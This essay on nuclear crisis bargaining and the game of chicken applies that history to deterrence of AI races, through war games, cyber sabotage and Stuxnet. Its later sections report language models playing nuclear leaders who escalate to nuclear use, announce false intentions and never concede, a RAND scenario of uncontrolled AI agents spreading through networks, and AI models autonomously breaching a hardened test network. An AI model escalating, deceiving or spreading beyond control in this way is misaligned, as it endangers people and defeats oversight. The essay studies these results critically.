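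The Americans also didn't behave much like competitors in risk-taking during the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded from the White House transcripts that nobody there wanted to keep outbidding the Soviets. Dixit and colleagues add that neither side was a single player. The Air Force general Curtis LeMay still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. If Khrushchev had thought that Kennedy couldn't restrain such men, he would have had little reason to comply.

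Chicken also assumes that leaders weigh the loss of prestige against the risk of war. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) argues that in ambiguous situations leaders tend to suppress this conflict and convince themselves that one policy will both protect their prestige and avoid war. A leader who believes that standing firm is also the best way to avoid war may not respond to a rising risk as the model predicts.

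### Crises that were other games

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 book *Conflict Among Nations* classified crises by how each government ranked the four possible outcomes, and chicken was only one of several types. In "called bluff", one side has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the other those of chicken, so the second side should give way. In "bully", one side would rather fight than compromise, and its opponent would rather yield than fight.

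Zagare (2018) reports in *The Deterrence Project* that their evidence consisted of sixteen case studies, thirteen of them written up in depth. Several of the crises predate nuclear weapons. Sixteen cases are too few to show how common each game is, and historians often have to infer what a government wanted from what it did. If a state is classed as playing chicken because it yielded, the label can't explain why it yielded.

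A threat that makes a rival back down once may not work the next time, as two crises before the First World War show. In 1909 Russia gave way when Austria-Hungary, with German support, threatened Serbia over the annexation of Bosnia. Five years later Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia again, and this time Russia mobilised and war followed. Russia had rearmed in the meantime and had firmer French support, but it may also have wanted to avoid a second humiliation.

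### Two studies with opposite answers

Statistical studies cover more cases, but two of them seem to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) finds that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) finds that nuclear states are no better than others at making threats work.

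| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 |
| What counts as a case | A nuclear state facing another in a crisis, whether or not it made a demand | A demand, backed by force, that another state change its behaviour |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its goals | The target does what the threat demanded |
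| Main comparison | Larger arsenals with smaller ones | Nuclear states with non-nuclear ones |

Kroenig can count a state as a winner if it successfully defends what it already has, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful compellence. Kroenig also leaves out threats against states without nuclear weapons. Both findings could therefore be true, if a larger arsenal helps against a nuclear rival but having nuclear weapons seldom helps a state coerce anyone else.

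*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that nuclear states did worse than non-nuclear states, succeeding 20% of the time compared with 32%. Nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. This is awkward for Kroenig's argument about nuclear superiority, because a monopoly is the greatest superiority a state can have. But the 20% rate represents only 10 successes in about 50 threats, and five more would have raised it to 30%, close to the non-nuclear rate.

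Kroenig's result is shakier. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and call the finding "extremely unrobust", because reasonable changes to the coding or the statistical model make it disappear. His theoretical argument is also disputed. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons can accept more risk because it would suffer less in a war. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, the political scientist Charles Glaser replies that this does not overcome the long-standing case against superiority under mutual assured destruction. If either side can destroy the other's society, extra warheads may make little difference.

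Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, cite Kennedy in support of Glaser's position, because the enormous American nuclear lead did not reassure Kennedy. The United States still got most of what it wanted in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but one crisis can't show whether its lead was the reason.

Whether the Cuban missile crisis counts as an American success also depends on how it is coded. A coder who asks only whether the target obeyed would record a success, because the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. A coder who asks whether each side achieved its goals has to give Khrushchev some credit for protecting Cuba and getting the Jupiter missiles removed. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questions how they decide which state was the "challenger". Either state could fit that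 label in the Cuban case, since the Soviet Union moved the missiles in and the United States demanded their removal.

Pooling the cases may be a mistake. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow different logics, so results depend on the choice of cases and methods. A Stimson Center essay proposes relying on a few crises in which leaders took serious risks and excluding episodes such as those in Congo and Angola. The remaining cases would be more relevant to brinkmanship, but there would be very few for statistical analysis.

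### The disputes that never became crises

Both studies include only disputes that became serious enough to be recorded in their data. Suppose a powerful state has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 80 of them the weaker state gives way at once, so there is no crisis. The other 20 involve unusually determined opponents, and the powerful state wins only 6. Its success rate in crises is 30%, although it gets its way in 86 of the 100 disputes.

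*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that superiority is associated with victory in a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but not when they are very unequal. Its explanation is that a state with a far smaller arsenal usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weaker states that do enter a crisis are therefore the ones least likely to yield.

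States also choose how much to demand. In an illustration on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. Both succeed half the time, but the strong states gain 45% on average and the weak ones 15%. States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Beardsley notes that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build them, and such states may also get into harder disputes.

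In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser think both camps have neglected selection. If states can back out before a confrontation, those that stay in will be well matched, and nobody can predict the winner by comparing arsenals. Nuclear advantages should matter more when a threat surprises the target, because the target had no chance to back out. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

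The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone who thought during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the risk of war was equally likely to be 1% or 60% should still have given the 60% figure a 29% chance of being right after the crisis ended peacefully. Twenty peaceful crises would not prove that each was safe, because if each carried a 5% risk of war, there would still be a 36% chance that all twenty ended peacefully.

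### From missiles to AI projects

Khrushchev wanted to install the missiles in secret and reveal them to Kennedy only once they were in place, much as a government might hide an intelligence recursion until it was complete. But Kennedy had photographs of the launch sites, and could later watch the Soviets take the missiles away. Even then, the two sides argued over details and verification until 20 November. It would be far harder for a state to prove that it had kept a promise to abandon an AI project.

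The stakes could also be higher in an AI crisis than they were in the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba changed the military balance "not at all", and the Soviet Union was no less secure after withdrawing them than before. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would lose much more by conceding, so it should be willing to run a greater risk. But a rival could sabotage an AI project without killing anyone, whereas an air strike on Cuba would probably have killed Soviet soldiers.

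A secret trade would be harder to arrange over AI than it was in 1962. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that, apart from himself and the president, only two or three people in Washington knew about the offer to remove the missiles from Turkey, and the missiles belonged to governments that could remove them under a pretext. If an American president secretly agreed to halt a leading AI project, managers and many engineers at the company would notice. A public agreement would be easier to verify, but it would expose both leaders to the criticism that President Kennedy avoided.

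Having time to think helped Kennedy in 1962. He kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days, and in that time he moved from favouring an air strike to favouring a blockade. If a recursion takes months, leaders could have longer to think. But if a rival damaged a training run and seemed about to strike again, they might have only hours. They would also depend on people they don't fully control, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. In 1962 these were pilots, submarine captains and local commanders. In a contest over AI they would include state hackers and security staff at private companies, who might mistake an intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

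## Experiments, war games and simulations of chicken

Researchers can have people play chicken for small stakes, put officials in a fictional crisis, or let language models act as heads of state. They can then repeat the game and change one feature at a time, such as the president or the deadline, which they can't do with a historical event like the Cuban missile crisis. The drawback is that the players don't risk a real war.

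### Chicken in the laboratory

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published an early set of experiments on chicken in 1966. Pairs played the game many times, with different penalties for a crash, and yielded more often when the penalty was larger, as the mixed equilibrium of the driving game predicts.

This is weak support for the equilibrium, because ordinary caution would have the same effect. A better test would make the crash worse for only one player, so that A loses 100 and B still loses 10. If people are simply cautious, A should yield more often, and B should respond by standing firm more often. In the mixed equilibrium, A still stands firm 10% of the time, while B's probability of standing firm drops from 10% to 1%, which raises A's average payoff from −0.1 to −0.01. So having more to lose from a war weakens a country's bargaining position if people are cautious, but strengthens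 it in the equilibrium.

Repeated play also gives players options that a single game doesn't. Two players who meet many times can take turns yielding, so that they never crash and each averages 0 in the driving game. A player can also accept a crash early to build a reputation for firmness. Neither option is much use if the first side to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, because the side that yielded might never get its turn. Repeated chicken is a better model of small, recurring disputes, such as those over hacking.

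States also consist of many people who disagree, unlike the lone drivers in the basic game. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996) used an experiment to compare chicken between two players, among four players, and between two teams of two. In the team version, players play chicken within their own team as well as against the other team.

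In theory, extra players can make a crash more likely. Suppose a player who yields loses 1 point, every player loses 10 points in a crash, and a crash happens only if nobody yields. With two players, each stands firm 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and the risk of a crash is 1%. With four players, each stands firm about 46% of the time, hoping one of the others will yield, and the risk rises to 4.6%. If any one of several AI developers could defuse a crisis by slowing down, each would have the same reason to wait for somebody else to do it.

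In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes experimental work on commitment tactics by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, which suggests that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. This supports the logic of Kahn's doomsday machine, but researchers can tell survey participants that a system is automatic, whereas a rival government would have to find out for itself.

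Experiments with students playing for small stakes support some conclusions better than others. If students yield more often when the penalty for a crash is larger, leaders plausibly do too. But the rate at which students crash is almost useless for estimating the probability of war, since students lose only a little money or some points and can play again.

### Expert games about AI rivalry

Expert games replace the table of payoffs with a story, and the players decide what is at stake. Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, typically has four teams, some representing governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown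 over time.

This is the kind of intervention that MAIM's proponents expect. It lends some support to Delaney's second premise, that a state facing disempowerment would resort to sabotage. But it is poor evidence that the threat of intervention deters anyone, because in these games the leader kept going until its rival attacked. Players also know that they are in a game, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that war games give people a strong bias towards action that real life does not. Waiting for better information is dull for a player, though an official who does so throughout a real crisis may be doing a good job.

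Players' beliefs about the technology seem to affect how aggressive they are. In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants advise an American president on a crisis involving advanced AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who thought the first country to succeed would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. But people who already favour confrontation may be more inclined to believe in such an advantage, so the belief need not be the cause.

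Random assignment avoids that problem. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran crisis games with experienced officials and randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The two results are compatible if officials treat a rival's existing AI as one more military tool but treat a race to AGI as a contest for lasting power. The CSIS games may also have been too few to reveal a modest effect.

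### When officials cannot tell who attacked

Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin. The attack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants play the president's senior national security advisers and discuss how to respond. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

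Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four two-hour sessions held in 2025. In every session, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
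| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The first and third responses are close to opposites, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever had carried out the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also feared further attacks, and said uncertainty about them would push them to act more aggressively.

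That last finding weakens the case for anonymous sabotage, because a victim may act on suspicion and could confront the wrong country. Suppose officials think that failing to mobilise against a guilty China would be three times as bad as mobilising against an innocent one. They should then mobilise once they put the chance of Chinese guilt above 25%, even if they think China is probably innocent.

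The attack in the RAND exercise killed people and disrupted daily life, so it would provoke a government more than a corrupted training run would. The exercise had no Chinese team, so nobody could answer an American mobilisation with a Chinese one. RAND designed it to find out what information and plans officials would want, rather than to measure how often they would choose force. The participants included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees, but only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in a single session. The exercises are good evidence that attribution would dominate the discussion, but weak evidence of what a president would decide.

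Participants in all four sessions also wanted a confidential channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. If the Americans wrongly suspected China of sabotage, China could also use the channel to deny responsibility before they acted.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play a crisis game hundreds of times and give written reasons for every move. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

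On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. If a side chose a nuclear option, even just a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more severe one, and the other side would see only the result.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
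|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching threats of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The count may be slightly too high, because two of the options above the threshold are threats rather than attacks. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves to all-out war.

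Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, in 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those at or above the level of a tactical strike. Judging whether nuclear moves helped would require comparing these figures with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

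### How the rules and prompts shaped the results

Payne's game gave territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory option, in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. The models didn't see the numerical value of each option, but they did see the territorial balance, so they could learn that escalation gained territory. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and mutual destruction ended the game only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Escalating gave a side a better territorial result whatever its rival did. For most of the escalation ladder, the game was therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to chicken, which makes the lack of concessions less surprising.

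The prompts also encouraged escalation. Each of the seven scenarios described severe consequences for losing or backing down, such as allies defecting or the government falling. The prompt for the scenario about fear of a first strike stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn.

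Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a set deadline. It was usually restrained in games without one and lost every such game against another model, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then launched several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out.

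If states behave the same way, a rival's past restraint would be a poor guide to what it will do when it thinks time is running out. MAIM could create this situation, because a threatener that sees a recursion about to begin may believe it has one last chance to strike.

But the evidence for a deadline effect is weak. GPT-5.2 won none of four games in one condition and six of eight in the other, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and more frightening stakes. They included the first-strike scenario and one about the survival of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, though he thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadline.

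Gemini's apparent use of the madman theory has a similar problem. It described its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But the prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning. The prompt doesn't explain the differences between the models, however, since all three played both leaders. Unpredictability also brought Gemini little success, as it won only a third of its games against the other models.

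### Simulations with different results

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same kind of escalation in their own simulation. Their AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

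League and Dawson suggest that the aggression may come from the goals of the game rather than from the models. In an essay that League and Dawson discuss, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to training data full of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy. League and Dawson have only a few runs of each version, so they can't settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs of a single model in a single scenario, varying whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu.

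Their explanation fits game theory, because an order to win the dispute changes how Red ranks the outcomes. If the same is true of governments, a leader who has publicly promised to win an AI race may behave very differently from one who has promised to keep the country safe, even with the same rival and the same weapons.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, also reports milder results. In the author's simulations, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining after severe damage. Payne's rules made such endings almost impossible, because if time ran out, the side with more territory won.

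### What a model's choices say about people

A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are now old, as are the three in Payne's tournament, so the size of the gap between models and people may have changed.

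Even an AI model that reasons well about strategy may be a poor stand-in for a frightened president. In an April 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie describe war game data as fundamentally human, because it is valuable for showing how people with different careers, habits and tolerance for risk make decisions under stress. Running more games with one model measures that model more precisely, including any bias it has, but does not supply that variety.

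Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. This is a serious weakness for studying a race to superintelligence, which has no historical record to repeat. A model playing a Chinese leader might fall back on what Cold War strategists wrote about missiles, though they wrote nothing about intelligence recursion.

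Some researchers use AI to play only the adversary. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of Americans played Washington in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent may reproduce Chinese methods better than an American in the same role would. But doctrine and past operations don't reveal how much Chinese leaders privately fear an American superintelligence.

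Simulations are much better evidence about AI advisers than about human leaders. If governments come to rely on models for advice in a crisis, the models' tendencies will matter whether or not they resemble human ones. GPT-5.2's record suggests that an adviser that seems cautious in calm conditions may recommend far more aggressive action when its instructions mention a deadline, so a government should test it under both conditions first.

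## Cyber operations as a means of deterrence

Supporters of MAIM would rather states hacked each other's AI projects than bombed them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some cyberattacks leave few obvious signs, partly because training runs can fail unpredictably on their own, and so cause little diplomatic trouble. That helps a saboteur, but a state that wants to deter a rival needs the rival to know what it can do. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem and signalling one's intentions as a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear solution.

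### Why a cyberattack makes an awkward threat

Investigators may need months to trace a cyberattack, and their first guess can be wrong. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, gives the example of a huge theft of customer data from JPMorgan Chase, which many people blamed on Russia until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. Nye doesn't think this rules out deterrence, since governments can combine computer forensics with other intelligence, and an attacker can't be sure how well it has hidden its identity. The public may be harder to convince. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many experts doubted the US government's claim that North Korea was responsible until a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks. The leak also exposed a source of American intelligence. Attribution matters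 less for MAIM if losing a project is enough to deter by itself, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

The effects of a cyberattack are also uncertain. An air force can photograph a bombed bridge, but hackers often can't tell how much of a system they have disabled or for how long. The victim may not know what the attacker intended. Nye quotes two scholars who note that a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something bigger or an accident during spying. The victim may also struggle to tell whether an intruder planted code to spy or to destroy. MAIM requires states to do both, so a racer that found a rival's monitoring tool in its data centre might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

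The most basic difficulty is that demonstrating a cyber capability can destroy it. A missile still works after a military parade, but a cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the victim can repair once it learns of it. Nye observes that even an anonymous attack can have this effect, because the victim can publish the attacker's code and let everyone fix the flaw. A state might instead let its rival discover a limited intrusion, but the rival would then search for others. Nye wonders whether Russia and China meant the United States to find the malware they reportedly left in its power grid.

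Even when kept secret, these tools don't last forever. In a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined about 200 tools for exploiting flaws that software makers didn't know about, and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. If flaws come to light at a constant rate, each tool has an 87% chance of still working after a year, and an operation that needs four has a 56% chance of still being possible. If the average life fell to one year, the operation's chance would fall to about 2%. A state that relied on cyberattack for a standing threat would have to keep replacing its tools, and would have no safe way to show its rival that it had done so.

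### Four ways to dissuade an attacker

Nye considers it misleading to compare cyber deterrence with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but states can live with some hacking, as they live with some crime. He lists four ways to discourage hacking: punishment, which doesn't have to be another cyberattack; denial, which includes recovering so quickly that an attack looks pointless; entanglement; and norms.

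Entanglement means the attacker would suffer from the damage too. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell off dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank replied that this would be very expensive for China, and the government sided with the bank. Norms deter attacks because breaking them can hurt a state's reputation. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017), a summary of Nye's article, notes that neither mechanism is likely to restrain North Korea much, because it has so few ties to the world economy.

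Entanglement can also backfire. Nye notes that trade with the United States didn't stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, and that the American embargo helped cause the attack by convincing Japanese leaders that they would be strangled if they waited. American limits on chip exports to China could have a similar but milder effect, since they give China less to lose.

Nye asks how to deter cyberattacks, whereas MAIM uses cyberattacks to deter something else. All four of his mechanisms would therefore restrain the saboteur, and MAIM's threat becomes harder to believe as states get better at deterring cyberattacks in general. China might hold back because it feared retaliation, because American data centres could recover quickly, because its own economy would suffer, or because other countries would condemn an attack on a civilian company. In the three-move game described earlier, the threatener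 should strike only if the risk of war is below 3%. If economic and diplomatic losses lower its payoff from striking by 6, that threshold falls to 1.8%.

### Constant contact instead of a stand-off

*Cyber Persistence Theory* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2022) argues that deterrence is the wrong model for most of what states do to each other's networks. NSI's *How strategy must align* (2023), a presentation of the theory, derives it from a few features of cyberspace. Everything is connected, so rivals are always in contact. The technology keeps changing, anyone can get it, and it always has weaknesses. A state that waits to be attacked and then punishes the attacker is therefore always reacting. Hackers also seldom coerce their victims with threats. They take what they want, and the victim finds out later, if at all. On this view, a state becomes secure by closing its own weaknesses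 before rivals find them and by disrupting rivals' operations as they happen. US Cyber Command calls its version of this "persistent engagement".

*Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) applies the argument to American policy. For years, American governments threatened to answer serious cyberattacks at a time and in a manner of their choosing, but they usually responded with sanctions, indictments and public blame. The attacks became more frequent and more sophisticated. Fischerkeller and Harknett think the strategy itself was wrong, whereas several senators blamed a lack of effort by the government. A penalty deters only if it exceeds what the attacker expects to gain. If the victim catches and punishes one intrusion in five, each punishment has to harm the intruder more than five times as much as an intrusion benefits it,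 which would look out of all proportion to the offence.

If the theory applies to AI, rivals will constantly steal from and interfere with each other's projects instead of settling into a stand-off. They would copy model weights and research, occasionally slow down training, and stay below the level that might justify a military response. If such interference slowed a project by 10%, three years of work would take four months longer, although no single intrusion would be worth a crisis. According to a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing weights is arguably a "maiming attack" in its own right, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also benefits the thief whether or not the victim gives in. But a racer under constant interference learns that it can survive it, and no particular intrusion gives it a reason to stop.

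The theory of persistent engagement is best supported where the stakes of each encounter are small. Its evidence comes mainly from espionage, theft and political interference, none of which made a government think it was about to lose its independence. That evidence is little help in predicting what a state would do if it expected a rival to become dominant within months. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, Nye treats persistent engagement as one more way to deter attackers, since it raises their costs, rather than as a replacement for deterrence.

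### The attacks that have not happened

Even critics of deterrence accept that it seems to work against the worst cyberattacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett write that cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack "appear to be dissuaded", because the United States could respond with other kinds of force. They add that no state has yet attacked the United States through cyberspace on the scale of armed conflict. Nye suggests that it may be easier to deter a major state such as China from using force than to deter non-state groups from lesser attacks. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, likewise worried less about China than about weaker states with "nothing to lose".

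Hendrycks and Khoja cite the survival of the American power grid as evidence that a vague threat of retaliation can deter attacks. If they are right, the same threat might also protect American AI projects from the sabotage that MAIM relies on. An attack that permanently wrecked the leading project would be closer to an attack on the grid than to ordinary spying.

The absence of catastrophic attacks is weak evidence, though. Such attacks may be harder to carry out than they seem, but states may also have lacked a reason to attempt them, and a rival's bid for superintelligence might give them one.

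### What Stuxnet did to Iranian enrichment

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, malware that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Because international inspectors visited Natanz regularly, analysts have better data on the results than for almost any other cyberattack.

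The inspectors reported about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and about 3,800 in early 2010. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at the plant. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed they had set Iran back by 18 months to two years.

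Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in a 2013 article in the RUSI Journal. She called the evidence of damage circumstantial and found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its machines. She suggested that Iran might have benefited on balance, because the attack exposed weaknesses it could then fix. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Iran could have lost 1,000 centrifuges and still increased its output by running the others better. Nobody knows how much it would have produced without the attack. By the end of 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

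Suppose a similar attack disabled one in nine of the chips in an AI data centre. A six-month training run would then take about three weeks longer if the developer couldn't replace the chips. In the earlier example in which striking had a downside for the attacker, a strike had to delay the project by about two and a half months to be worthwhile. An attack that secretly made the finished model worse could do more harm, but the attacker would struggle to find out whether it had worked. Experts' estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused still differ by as much as two years, even though they had inspectors' counts.

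Stuxnet also wasn't a deterrent threat, because its makers designed the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns and made no demand of Iran. It is better evidence of how a victim responds to sabotage. Nye reports that some analysts believe Iran retaliated in 2012 and 2013 by disrupting American banks' websites. Many also blame Iran for a 2012 attack that destroyed about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. If these attributions are right, Iran responded with cyberattacks, partly against a third country, and didn't start a war.

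### Incidents, concessions and retaliation

Larger collections of cases support the same conclusion. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Most were minor, and they involved only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals. Valeriano, Maness and Benjamin Jensen extended the data to 192 operations between 2000 and 2014 for their 2018 book, *Cyber Strategy*. By their count, 11 of these, or about 6%, led the target to make a concession.

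The 6% success rate understates how well cyber coercion works, because many of the operations were espionage and never sought a concession. If half were espionage, the rate among the rest would be about 11%. The data also leave out operations that stayed secret, including any that made a government quietly give way. But MAIM requires a far higher success rate than either figure, and on the issue that a racer may care about most.

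In a 2019 study of the war in Ukraine, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks with that of about 26,000 military operations between 2014 and 2016 to see whether either affected the other. The cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides struggled to respond to events on the battlefield. This suggests that a government with more pressing concerns can absorb cyberattacks, although the technology was less advanced then and neither side's hackers were as capable as China's or America's are now.

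### Whether cyberattacks lead to escalation

Jacquelyn Schneider analysed six war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and experts managed a growing crisis. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and players tended not to respond to cyberattacks with force.

Players in a game may hold back for many reasons, so Schneider and Sarah Kreps tested the idea with a survey experiment, published in 2019. They asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks on the United States that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to use force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects. Kreps and Schneider call this a "firebreak", a gap that stops a conflict from spreading.

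The firebreak makes MAIM's threat of cyberattack easier to believe but also easier to defy. It may not hold when people die. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants who suspected China of the deadly attack wanted to treat it as an act of war. None of these studies tested an attack on a project that the victim thought would decide its future.

In a larger set of games, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Their 2023 article reports that overconfidence in cyber weapons was a greater danger than fear of being hacked. Teams that were too confident in their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate incentive to use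 nuclear weapons first, though teams that knew they were vulnerable sometimes delegated or automated the decision to launch. A state that threatens sabotage might similarly trust its tools too much and carry out the threat when it should have negotiated.

### The December 2026 test

AI itself may be making cyberattacks more reliable. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had ever built, called Zero Energy. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it, working with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest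 cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | n/a | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | n/a | $429 | $168 |

The models worked without human help, and in ways AISI hadn't seen in its earlier tests. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

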